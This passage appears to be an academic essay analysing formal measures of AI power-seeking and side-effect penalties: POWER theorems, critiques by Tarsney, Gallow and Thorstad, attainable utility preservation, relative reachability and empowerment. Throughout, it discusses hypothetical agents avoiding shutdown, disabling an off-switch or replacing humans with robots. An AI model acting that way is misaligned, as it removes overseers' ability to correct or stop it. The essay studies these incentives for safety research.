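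The space of all reward distributions has infinitely many dimensions and no equivalent of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The post attributes this point to Turner and colleagues, who made it in reply to their paper's reviewers. The post then describes two substitutes. One amounts to drawing a single reward function uniformly at random. The other, a Dirichlet process, generates random distributions scattered around a central one, here the uniform distribution. The post's author considers both unsuccessful, partly because they make the uniform distribution too central and partly because they omit many distributions that a broad prior should cover.

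The pairing argument can answer part of this objection. The post proves that a prior over distributions can assign a probability to the set of distributions that give one state more POWER than another. Suppose the prior gives any such set the same probability before and after a permutation. The swap φ turns every distribution that favours Room L into one that favours Room R, so a distribution drawn from the whole space is at least as likely to favour Room R as Room L. A sceptic who accepts this symmetry can therefore read "most" in the ordinary sense without choosing a particular prior, but rejecting it would also remove the reason to accept counting distributions within each orbit.

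Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues for the symmetry on grounds of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes should be as likely as any permutation of it. Tarsney also requires that the prior not rule out any region of possible utility functions. He criticises the existing theorems for assuming particular kinds of goals and environments, such as a discounted sum of rewards collected state by state. His own framework uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes.

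As with forecasts, this justification suits predictions about an unknown agent better than a measure of power. Someone who knows that people want clinics more than ruby walls would need a reason to set that knowledge aside and keep using the symmetric prior. Tarsney also finds that convergence on power is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome is well placed whatever it wants, so the prior matters less.

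### More choices without more safety

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random goals but reaches more limited conclusions. He models desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. In a one-off decision, such desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts.

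This is consistent with the advantage of Room R, because entering a room is the start of a plan rather than a one-off act. The two rooms offer five complete plans, one for each outcome. In Gallow's model, each plan is equally likely to be the best if the numbers all come from the same bell curve, and three of the five begin with Room R. Gallow accepts this bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He also finds a bias, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present desires, and another towards leaving less to chance. The last arises because an act with only one possible outcome is as good or bad as that outcome, while the value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them. Acts with only one possible outcome therefore tend to have more extreme values, and are more often the best.

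His main point is that having more choices is different from staying alive. For example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin by playing, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan at the start will probably play.

The result is the same for POWER if each safe ending is a separate permanent state. Under the IID uniform distribution, a safe ending and death both have the minimum POWER of 1/2, while surviving a round leads to a state that has more because it still offers a choice. Playing roulette therefore leads to more expected POWER than taking the safe option. Turner and colleagues' claim about shutdown depends on a model in which survival is the branch with many outcomes, which is not true of every model.

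Gallow adds that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Theorems about POWER alone do not show that an action is worth taking, since it can lead to more POWER and still be a detour for most goals. Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 are more relevant because they concern what is optimal.

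### Counting sheep

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests the counting by changing the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other, and each state corresponds to a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most permutations favour entering it.

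Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, designers could deal with shutdown avoidance by offering it to them. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see little difference between kinds of sheep-counting, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support.

The conclusion that agents would enter Dreamland is consistent with the mathematics, which assumes rewards that treat all the sheep states as separate prizes, but it is much less plausible as a prediction. Most people would probably say that an agent with a thousand ways to count sheep has hardly any power, and the same intuition makes three shades of red look like a poor substitute for a clinic and a school. Applying that intuition requires specifying which outcomes are similar enough to share a reward, and permutations that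 move rewards freely between states ignore similarity.

Thorstad's other main objection is that facts about permuted goals do not explain what an agent with particular goals will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Reversing the two numbers would make him a robber, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks a capable agent with reasonably good training could likewise come to prefer shutdown to harming people, however many harmful outcomes there are.

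Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They write that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to encourage power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", and that people do have such information because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage the bad kind of power-seeking. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that they do not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others. Thorstad presses this last point, arguing that an agent's tendency to keep its own options open is far from a tendency to take control of humanity.

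Turner and Tadepalli are more cautious about rewards in the 2022 paper. They say in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, because training with a reward does not guarantee a system that pursues it. They also list cases in which their results are not concerning or do not apply, including systems aligned with human interests and systems that are not retargetable. For trained systems, then, the permutations describe changes to the training signal, and any conclusion about goals needs a further assumption about how training turns that signal into goals.

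If a thousand times as many settings lead an agent to avoid shutdown as to accept it, designers who want it to accept shutdown have to make some accepting settings more than a thousand times as likely as some avoiding ones. Thorstad's example of the old lady suggests that ordinary moral upbringing achieves something comparable. Counting permutations cannot establish whether a particular system's training does so, which is an empirical question.

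## Attainable utility preservation and its auxiliary rewards

AUP's penalty uses a set of goals to restrain an agent rather than to measure its power. Turner and colleagues got good results with randomly generated goals, so the method might seem to work without anyone judging which goals matter.

### How the penalty works

The agent acts in an MDP with a task reward R and a "no-op" action, written ∅, which does nothing for one step. The designer adds an auxiliary set of reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. For each one, Q(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that auxiliary goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

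$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The agent estimates how well it could do at each auxiliary goal after taking the action and after doing nothing, then adds up the differences. The auxiliary set need not include the designer's intended goal.

Since the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

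$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

The penalty weight λ loosely reflects how badly the designer thinks R might be misspecified. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward afterward, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the reward for finishing becomes 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 that reward is still 0.33, but if λ is above 1 the agent never finishes.

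Doubling every auxiliary reward leaves the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE unchanged, but doubling only one gives that goal twice the weight, as it would in POWER. Adding a constant to every reward cannot change how POWER ranks states, but it can weaken this penalty. At γ = 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to every Q. The 250 cancels in PENALTY but increases SCALE, which reduces the agent's penalty for the same action. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to set SCALE to the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem.

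The designer must also choose what to compare the action with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how this choice, the baseline, can create bad incentives. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry person. An agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because nobody can do anything with it once the person has eaten it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in that baseline.

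AUP uses a "stepwise inaction" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is therefore penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To detect delayed effects, AUP can simulate several steps of inaction after both the action and doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct goal. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived, and the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way would put it in order. Stepwise inaction assumes that those processes, including other people, keep responding to what the agent does. These assumptions can fail. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would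 receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Why gains do not cancel losses

Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that raises two of them to 15 and lowers the other two to 5 leaves the average at 10, so a measure like POWER would not change. PENALTY is 20 and SCALE is 40, so at λ = 0.67 the action reduces the agent's reward by about a third of a point. Lowering all four goals to 5 or raising all four to 15 would reduce it by the same amount.

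If Δᵢ is the change in attainable utility for the i-th goal, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\Delta_i\right|,$$

with equality only if no goal gains while another loses. The left-hand side is the change in the average, and the right-hand side is the AUP penalty per goal.

This makes AUP less sensitive than POWER to the weights of the goals in some cases. Suppose an agent would enter Room L by default, but can take an action that puts it in Room R instead. With equally weighted indicator rewards for the five outcomes, the action raises POWER by 1/5. If the clinic and the school have weights of 0.3 each, the action lowers POWER by 1/5. A weighted version of PENALTY is 1 in both cases, because the action makes two goals impossible and three possible, and the five weights add up to 1. The weights still affect SCALE, which depends on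 what the agent could attain in Room L. The ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is 2.5 with equal weights and about 1.7 with the unequal weights.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the correct goal, because people must remain able to correct the agent. If an agent is about to be shut down, disabling the off-switch preserves its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 blog post in which Turner set out an earlier version of AUP, gives the related example of a shutdown button that could be either a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The agent needs more information to tell which it is.

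### Tests in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. In Options, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck. In Damage, it has to avoid bumping into a human, and in Correction it has to leave an off-switch alone even though this means never reaching the goal. In Offset, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and in Interference it should not stop a pallet on its way to a human. Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and causing the side effect brought a penalty of 2 that the agent could not observe.

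Each trial used 30 new auxiliary reward functions drawn from the IID uniform distribution. The main AUP agent planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world. The researchers compared it with a standard learner without a penalty, a model-free version of AUP that learned only from experience, and three versions that each changed one design choice. They also tested relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

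| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
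| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Model-free AUP failed Correction because it could not simulate delayed effects. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so waiting one step appears to lose very little reward. With an auxiliary goal that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1. The penalty would be about 250 if disabling the switch were compared with the shutdown that follows continued inaction.

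The agent needed only five random goals. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, a designer might have to draw an enormous number of reward functions to get one that resembled "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues conclude that attainable utilities for different goals are correlated. A crate stuck in a corner, for example, gets in the way of many goals that require it to be somewhere else.

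The table shows that the baseline and the penalty for gains both affected the results. It provides less evidence about the effect of the reward distribution, because every version of AUP used the same one, and relative reachability, which uses indicator rewards, also had a different baseline and counted only losses. The worlds were also very small, and the researchers chose in advance the one event in each that would count as a side effect.

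### One random reward in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from gridworlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. SafeLife is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moving among the cells can start a chain of changes. With so many states, giving each one its own random reward would have made the auxiliary goals extremely hard to learn.

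The agent had a single auxiliary reward. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the resulting images were used to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. This one compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty. A second version, AUP-proj, replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the values in a shrunken image.

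The benchmark measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The agent earned rewards for maintaining grey cells in certain areas in the "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The main baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects of AUP, relative to PPO | Reward of AUP, relative to PPO | Side effects of AUP-proj |
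|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher | slightly below PPO |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar | about the same as PPO |
| append-still | 63% | lower | slightly above AUP |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | 52% of PPO |

A simpler penalty is based on how many cells differ from their starting values. The agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in prune-still-easy and append-still, but it consistently earned less reward. AUP had a clearer advantage in append-spawn, where new yellow cells keep appearing at random, because the agent with the simpler penalty usually earned nothing there.

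These results are encouraging, but Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments, and AUP's performance seemed to depend on which environments the random generator had produced. They also suspect that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, in which case some of AUP's advantage in reward came from something other than preserving options.

### What the designer still fixes

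The randomly generated goals give no information about what the designer wants, because someone who wanted to protect the green cells could generate exactly the same auxiliary rewards as someone who wanted to destroy them. But the goals are still drawn from a distribution, and the more of them the designer draws, the more closely the average penalty per goal reflects that distribution.

The reward distribution can determine which of two actions AUP penalizes more. Suppose an agent will enter Room L unless it acts. One action would remove the school from the available outcomes, while another would keep both buildings available and add two shades of red. With indicator rewards, the first action changes one goal and the second changes two, so the second has twice the penalty. Under the IID uniform distribution, the first action has the larger penalty, because it lowers the expected best reward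 from 2/3 to 1/2, a change of 1/6, while the second raises it from 2/3 to 4/5, a change of 2/15. SCALE is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. As with POWER, treating all the outcomes alike doesn't determine which action ranks higher.

In SafeLife, the sampling rule also included the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on images can only capture what appears in them, and compressing each image to one number discards almost everything. The choice of encoder can still matter a lot. AUP-proj, which used a random projection instead, also had uninformative rewards, but it had little effect on side effects in three of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder gave the reward more structure than a random projection could.

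They also found that using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, which surprised them because more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. Compressing the image to more than one number also tended to increase side effects, perhaps because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. A designer therefore can't assume that adding more random rewards will make the penalty more neutral.

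Choosing the penalty weight can bring in values more directly. When Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties, they tried eight weights for each and kept the one that scored best according to the designer's true preferences. The agent never saw these preferences, but the experimenters used them to decide how cautious it should be.

The SafeLife benchmark also assumes that the green patterns are worth keeping. Turner and colleagues state that the "true" reward in their tests encodes preferences about the existing patterns. If the green cells represented mould that people wanted to remove, an agent that left them alone would get a perfect side-effect score despite failing to do what people wanted. Random auxiliary goals can help an agent preserve existing patterns, but whether those patterns are worth preserving depends on what people want.

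Turner and colleagues expected that relevant auxiliary goals might sometimes work better than random ones. For example, a designer could train a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use those three skills as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. The robot would be sensitive to anything that affected vases, cleanliness or widget-making. This gives the designer more control, but requires the designer to choose goals that reflect what matters in the factory.

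### Reachable states and future tasks

Relative reachability makes its set of goals easier to see. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as the largest expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to get there. It is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never reach it. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state s′:

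$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\left(\text{Reach}(s';y)-\text{Reach}(s;y),\,0\right).$$

AUP generalises relative reachability if it uses one indicator reward per state and the agent cannot return to that state in the same episode. Relative reachability therefore in effect gives every state equal weight as a possible goal and counts only losses of reachability.

Suppose that in the two-room world, the number of steps to reach a state doesn't matter. An agent that ends up in Room R instead of Room L loses access to the clinic, the school and Room L, so its penalty is 3/7. The penalty for ending up in Room L instead of Room R is 4/7, because the agent loses access to three shades and Room R. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often care much more about reaching some states than others. They suggest giving each state its own weight, which the agent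 could learn from human feedback.

They also tested relative reachability and AUP's measure of change with each baseline in three gridworlds. With the stepwise inaction baseline, agents using either measure avoided taking the sushi, putting the vase back on the belt and pushing a box into a corner. This fits what Turner and colleagues expected, that relative reachability would do as well as AUP in their own tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains. In worlds this small, the baseline seems to matter more than the choice between indicator rewards and random ones.

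Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a reason to care about reachable states in the first place, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later. They reward the agent for how well it could complete an unknown future task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s).$$

F is the probability distribution over future tasks, β sets their importance, and D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Each task is to reach one particular state, and V*ᵢ is the optimal value for task i. The sum is therefore an average optimal value over indicator rewards, much like the average in POWER, but here it is part of the agent's objective. In the experiments, every possible goal state has the same probability.

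Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. In one example, a world with two states moves irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. Staying in the first state keeps both possible future tasks achievable. The agent's incentive to intervene therefore depends on the task distribution, and disappears only if the second task is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99.

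Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive in deterministic worlds by imagining a second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. It therefore gains nothing by preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In these worlds, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

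In the smaller gridworlds, an exact version of the method avoided every side effect and did not interfere with the sushi. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest gridworld, which had three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation reduced the average number of side effects there from 3 to about 1 per episode.

The 2020 paper also identifies a problem with AUP's stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. AUP can penalise the agent for opening the door, but once the door is open, a broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent with one that has done nothing from the start. In their earlier experiments, this baseline led an agent to put a rescued vase back on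 a conveyor belt. In both cases the agent undoes a consequence of its own action, but closing the door saves a vase, while returning the rescued vase to the belt breaks it. Deciding which consequences an agent should undo requires some knowledge of what people want.

The future-task paper leaves the choice of F open and suggests that an agent could learn it from human feedback.

### Other agents' goals

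AUP, relative reachability and the future-task method all measure the acting agent's own abilities. In the 2018 post, Turner considered using humanity's attainable utilities but thought them too complicated, and he argued that the agent's own were a proxy that led to better behaviour. This proxy may miss some losses to people, though, because a robot may have no use for a tool that a person will later need.

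Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the expected welfare of others to the agent's reward. They assume a probability distribution over value functions, which describe how well other agents can expect to do from each state. Separate "caring coefficients" set the weights on the agent's own reward and on the expected welfare of others.

In one experiment, two agents each need the same key to make a box. When the first agent cares very little about the second, it leaves with the key and gets a total reward of −24, while the second gets −123. With a slightly higher caring coefficient, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its total to −25 and raises the second agent's to −33. If the first agent cares more about the second than about itself, it lets the second use the key first. The first agent then gets −33 and the second gets −25.

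How the agent combines other people's interests also matters. In another example, six agents want to play with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. Maximising the average puts the doll close to most of the others, while improving the worst case puts it closer to whoever is furthest away. If the agent must avoid making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it found it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not propose a way to get a realistic distribution over other agents' values. They also acknowledge that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that the coefficients could serve unfair or harmful purposes. Their method requires the designer to choose explicitly whose goals count.

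### Whether a penalty can ignore values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded to *Towards a New Impact Measure* by arguing that an impact measure, a penalty for changing the world too much, can hardly meet three requirements at once: not depending on human values, preventing every catastrophic plan, and still letting the AI system do something useful. A penalty that always exceeds the agent's allowance would meet the first two, but the agent would never act. AUP comes close to this when the penalty weight is too high. In SafeLife, for example, the agent eventually stopped moving.

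Turner sets a more modest goal for the penalty. He wrote in the 2018 post that a safe impact measure might leave us with badly aligned agents that do small bad things instead of big ones. In a later comment there, he argued that an agent with a flawed goal has reason to hurt people mostly because doing so makes it better able to achieve that goal. If he is right, penalising the agent for gaining this ability could prevent the worst outcomes without requiring any particular knowledge of human values.

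The penalty still has to register the dangerous plan, which depends on the auxiliary set. The 2018 version used every computable utility function over the agent's actions and observations, rather than selecting particular ones. Another commenter objected that the method depends crucially on having a good set of utilities, and described an agent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave in the same way. This might not change the agent's ability to achieve goals defined only in terms of human behaviour. Including every computable goal causes the opposite problem, because some of those goals reward a particular action for its own sake. Every action other than doing nothing then changes the agent's ability to achieve something, even if nobody would care about the change.

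In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna largely agreed with Shah that an impact measure cannot be both independent of values and useful. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People wouldn't mind if the water were ordinary, but they might if it were special. The agent cannot know which differences matter without information about human preferences.

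She did not think this made impact measures pointless. Designers could include human preferences in the way the measure represents the world, in the weights it gives to different options, or both. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might make the agent's reward function easier to interpret.

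## What has to be chosen in information-theoretic empowerment

To compute empowerment, someone has to specify which actions count, what the agent can sense, how far ahead to look and how actions lead to outcomes. Each of these choices can change which of two situations scores higher. Empowerment does not require choosing a reward distribution or sampling auxiliary rewards.

### Counting outcomes in bits

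The n-step empowerment of a state is the channel capacity from the agent's next n actions to what its sensor registers afterwards. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, treat each sequence of n actions as one large action, so an agent with six actions has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 three-step actions. If A is the sequence and Sₙ is the sensor reading after it, the n-step empowerment of state s is

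$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S_n\mid s) = \max_{p(a)}\left[H(S_n\mid s) - H(S_n\mid A,s)\right].$$

In a deterministic world, the sequence fixes the reading, so the last term is 0 and only the entropy of the reading remains. This entropy is largest when all possible readings are equally likely. If the agent can produce k different readings, the maximum is log₂ k. Computing empowerment then means counting the outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart.

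Room L has an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and Room R has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A person in a room with one exit has 0 bits, as does a person stuck in the clinic, because empowerment, unlike POWER, doesn't count the reward a person might get by luck.

The logarithm matters when an action has an uncertain result. The coin toss between a room with one exit and a room with four has an average empowerment of (0 + 2)/2 = 1 bit, the same as Room L, even though it leads to 2.5 exits on average, more than Room L has. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, caution in a footnote that empowerment is strictly a "pseudo-utility", so its average over a gamble may not reflect what the gamble is worth. Someone comparing whole regions rather than single states also has to choose how to combine the states' scores. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*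 (2026), a paper on what makes something an agent, uses the median.

### How capacity weights the actions

Mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting states depends on how often the agent takes each action, so for an agent that nobody has programmed yet, someone has to choose how much weight each action gets. Jung and colleagues consider two natural options: weighting all actions evenly, or using the weights that maximise the mutual information. In their example, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With even weights, the result is almost always the same state, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The maximum, called the capacity, is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the same as for an agent with just two actions that lead to two different states.

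The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard way to compute capacity, starts with even weights and repeatedly shifts weight towards actions with more distinctive outcomes. In a deterministic world, each round divides an action's weight by the current probability of its outcome, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In this example, the 99 similar actions start with a combined weight of 0.99 and their shared outcome has probability 0.99, so dividing gives them a combined weight of 1. The hundredth action's weight likewise goes from 0.01 to 1. After rescaling, each outcome has probability 1/2, and adding more copies of the first action would not change this.

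Capacity therefore does not depend on the arbitrary choice of how finely to divide up the list of actions. POWER does not depend on it either, because an optimal policy needs only one of several actions that do the same thing.

Duplicate outcomes, however, can raise empowerment. Suppose that each of the 99 actions also leaves a scuff mark on a different floor tile, and the sensor registers which tile. All 100 outcomes are now distinguishable, so capacity is reached when each has a probability of 1/100, and empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 6.64. The calculation does not take into account that 99 of the outcomes are much the same, so someone has to merge them beforehand by choosing a sensor that ignores scuff marks. The equal weights also look rather like a uniform distribution over goals, although the formula does not include goals.

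### How far ahead to look

Jung and colleagues work through an example world with three states and two actions, in which an agent that enters state 3 can never leave. They express the results as an effective number of outcomes, so 1 means no influence and 2 means as much influence as a free choice between two distinct outcomes.

| State and weighting | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
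|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, even weights | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| State 2, even weights | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 1, capacity | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2, capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With even weights, the score of state 2 drops towards 1 because a growing share of the possible sequences end in the trap. The redundant sequences don't affect capacity, which stays at 2. But the ranking still depends on the horizon. State 2 has more empowerment at a horizon of one step, and state 1 has more at every longer horizon in the table.

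A short horizon can also exclude an option completely. In another of their examples, a taxi on a five-by-five grid can move in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off. With a horizon of three steps, a waiting passenger increases the taxi's empowerment only when the taxi is within two squares, since two moves and a pick-up take three steps. From three squares away, the passenger adds nothing to the taxi's empowerment, even though the taxi could pick them up in four steps.

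Researchers often keep the horizon short because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with it. The taxi has about 60 million ten-step sequences. Jung and colleagues typically look three or five steps ahead, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) introduces a faster estimate based on sampling. The horizon in a published result may therefore reflect limits on computing time more than how far ahead the agent's influence extends.

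Turner and colleagues show in an appendix to the POWER paper that empowerment can't always be defined over an infinite horizon, which might otherwise seem a less arbitrary choice than a finite one. In their example, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even, so it never settles on a value as the horizon grows. A simple case is a person who starts in a lobby with two rooms, each of which leads only back to the lobby, and has to keep moving. Empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, because the person can end up in either room, and 0 for an even number, because the person always ends up in the lobby.

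POWER does not have this problem. Under the IID uniform distribution, its value in the lobby approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment's horizon is arbitrary and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. This criticism is fair if the agent's discount rate is known. But measuring a person's power usually requires choosing γ too, so POWER makes the choice about time smoother but doesn't remove it.

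### What the sensor registers

Suppose a cart can turn to face any of eight directions but cannot leave its spot, while a train can stop at any of 16 stations but always faces north. The cart has 3 bits of empowerment and the train has 0 if the sensor registers only direction, but the cart has 0 and the train has 4 if it registers only position.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit by representing the sensor as a matrix, C, which multiplies the future state and picks out "the components the agent seeks to control". If the state lists a position and then a heading, the matrix (0 1) keeps the heading and discards the position. In both main experiments, one with two linked pendulums and one with a flock of 125 agents, the sensor registers only the agent's own angle. The empowerment of a flock member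 therefore counts its ability to turn but not the places it could reach.

Under the usual flocking rules, these agents gradually line up and lose empowerment. When each one maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier study, agents that tried to keep as many distinct visual futures open as possible formed flocks that stayed together and moved in the same direction. Shah and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the choice of sensor matters, and expect other sensors to produce other patterns. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two studies also used different kinds of actions and methods of calculation.

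The body of a bacterium or a finished robot determines its sensor, and Klyubin and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they described empowerment as reflecting the properties of an agent's apparatus. Choosing the sensor is harder when measuring a person's power over their own life. People notice a change of paint immediately but may not notice a change to their pension for thirty years, so a designer who chose eyesight as the sensor and a short horizon would count only the change of paint.

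Salge and colleagues add that an agent can only estimate its empowerment from its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Someone who doesn't know that a door is unlocked has the same actual empowerment as someone who does, but a lower estimate of it. Anyone using the measure has to choose between actual and estimated empowerment.

### Which actions to allow, and how much noise

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* counts only the action sequences that an agent's initial budget covers. If the person in Room R can afford only one of the three shades, Room R has 0 bits and Room L, where both buildings are free, has more. What a person can afford is mostly a matter of fact, but whether to count shades they could get only by selling their house or stealing the paint is less clearly so, because it depends on what one thinks people can reasonably be expected to do.

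When actions vary continuously, as with the force on a lever, the budget is usually a limit on the strength of the actions. Shah and colleagues approximate the effects of small actions as linear and add random noise to the sensor. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the capacity takes the form

$$C = \max_{p_1+p_2+\dots\,\le\,P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{g_i\,p_i}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

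Here P is the budget, pᵢ is the part the agent allocates to the i-th independent effect, gᵢ is how strongly its actions produce that effect, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

One machine has a single strong lever, with g = 4, and another has two weak levers, with g = 1 for each. If the noise variance is 1 and the budget is 4, the strong lever provides about 2.04 bits and the two weak ones about 1.58. If the budget is 30, the ranking reverses, with about 3.46 bits for the strong lever and 4 for the weak ones. Because the formula depends only on the ratio of P to σ², keeping the budget at 4 and reducing the noise variance to about 0.13 also reverses the ranking.

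Units of measurement can have a similar effect. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its g by 10,000, and unless the noise is rescaled to match, control over that position contributes many more bits. The scale of the rewards acted as a hidden weight in POWER for much the same reason.

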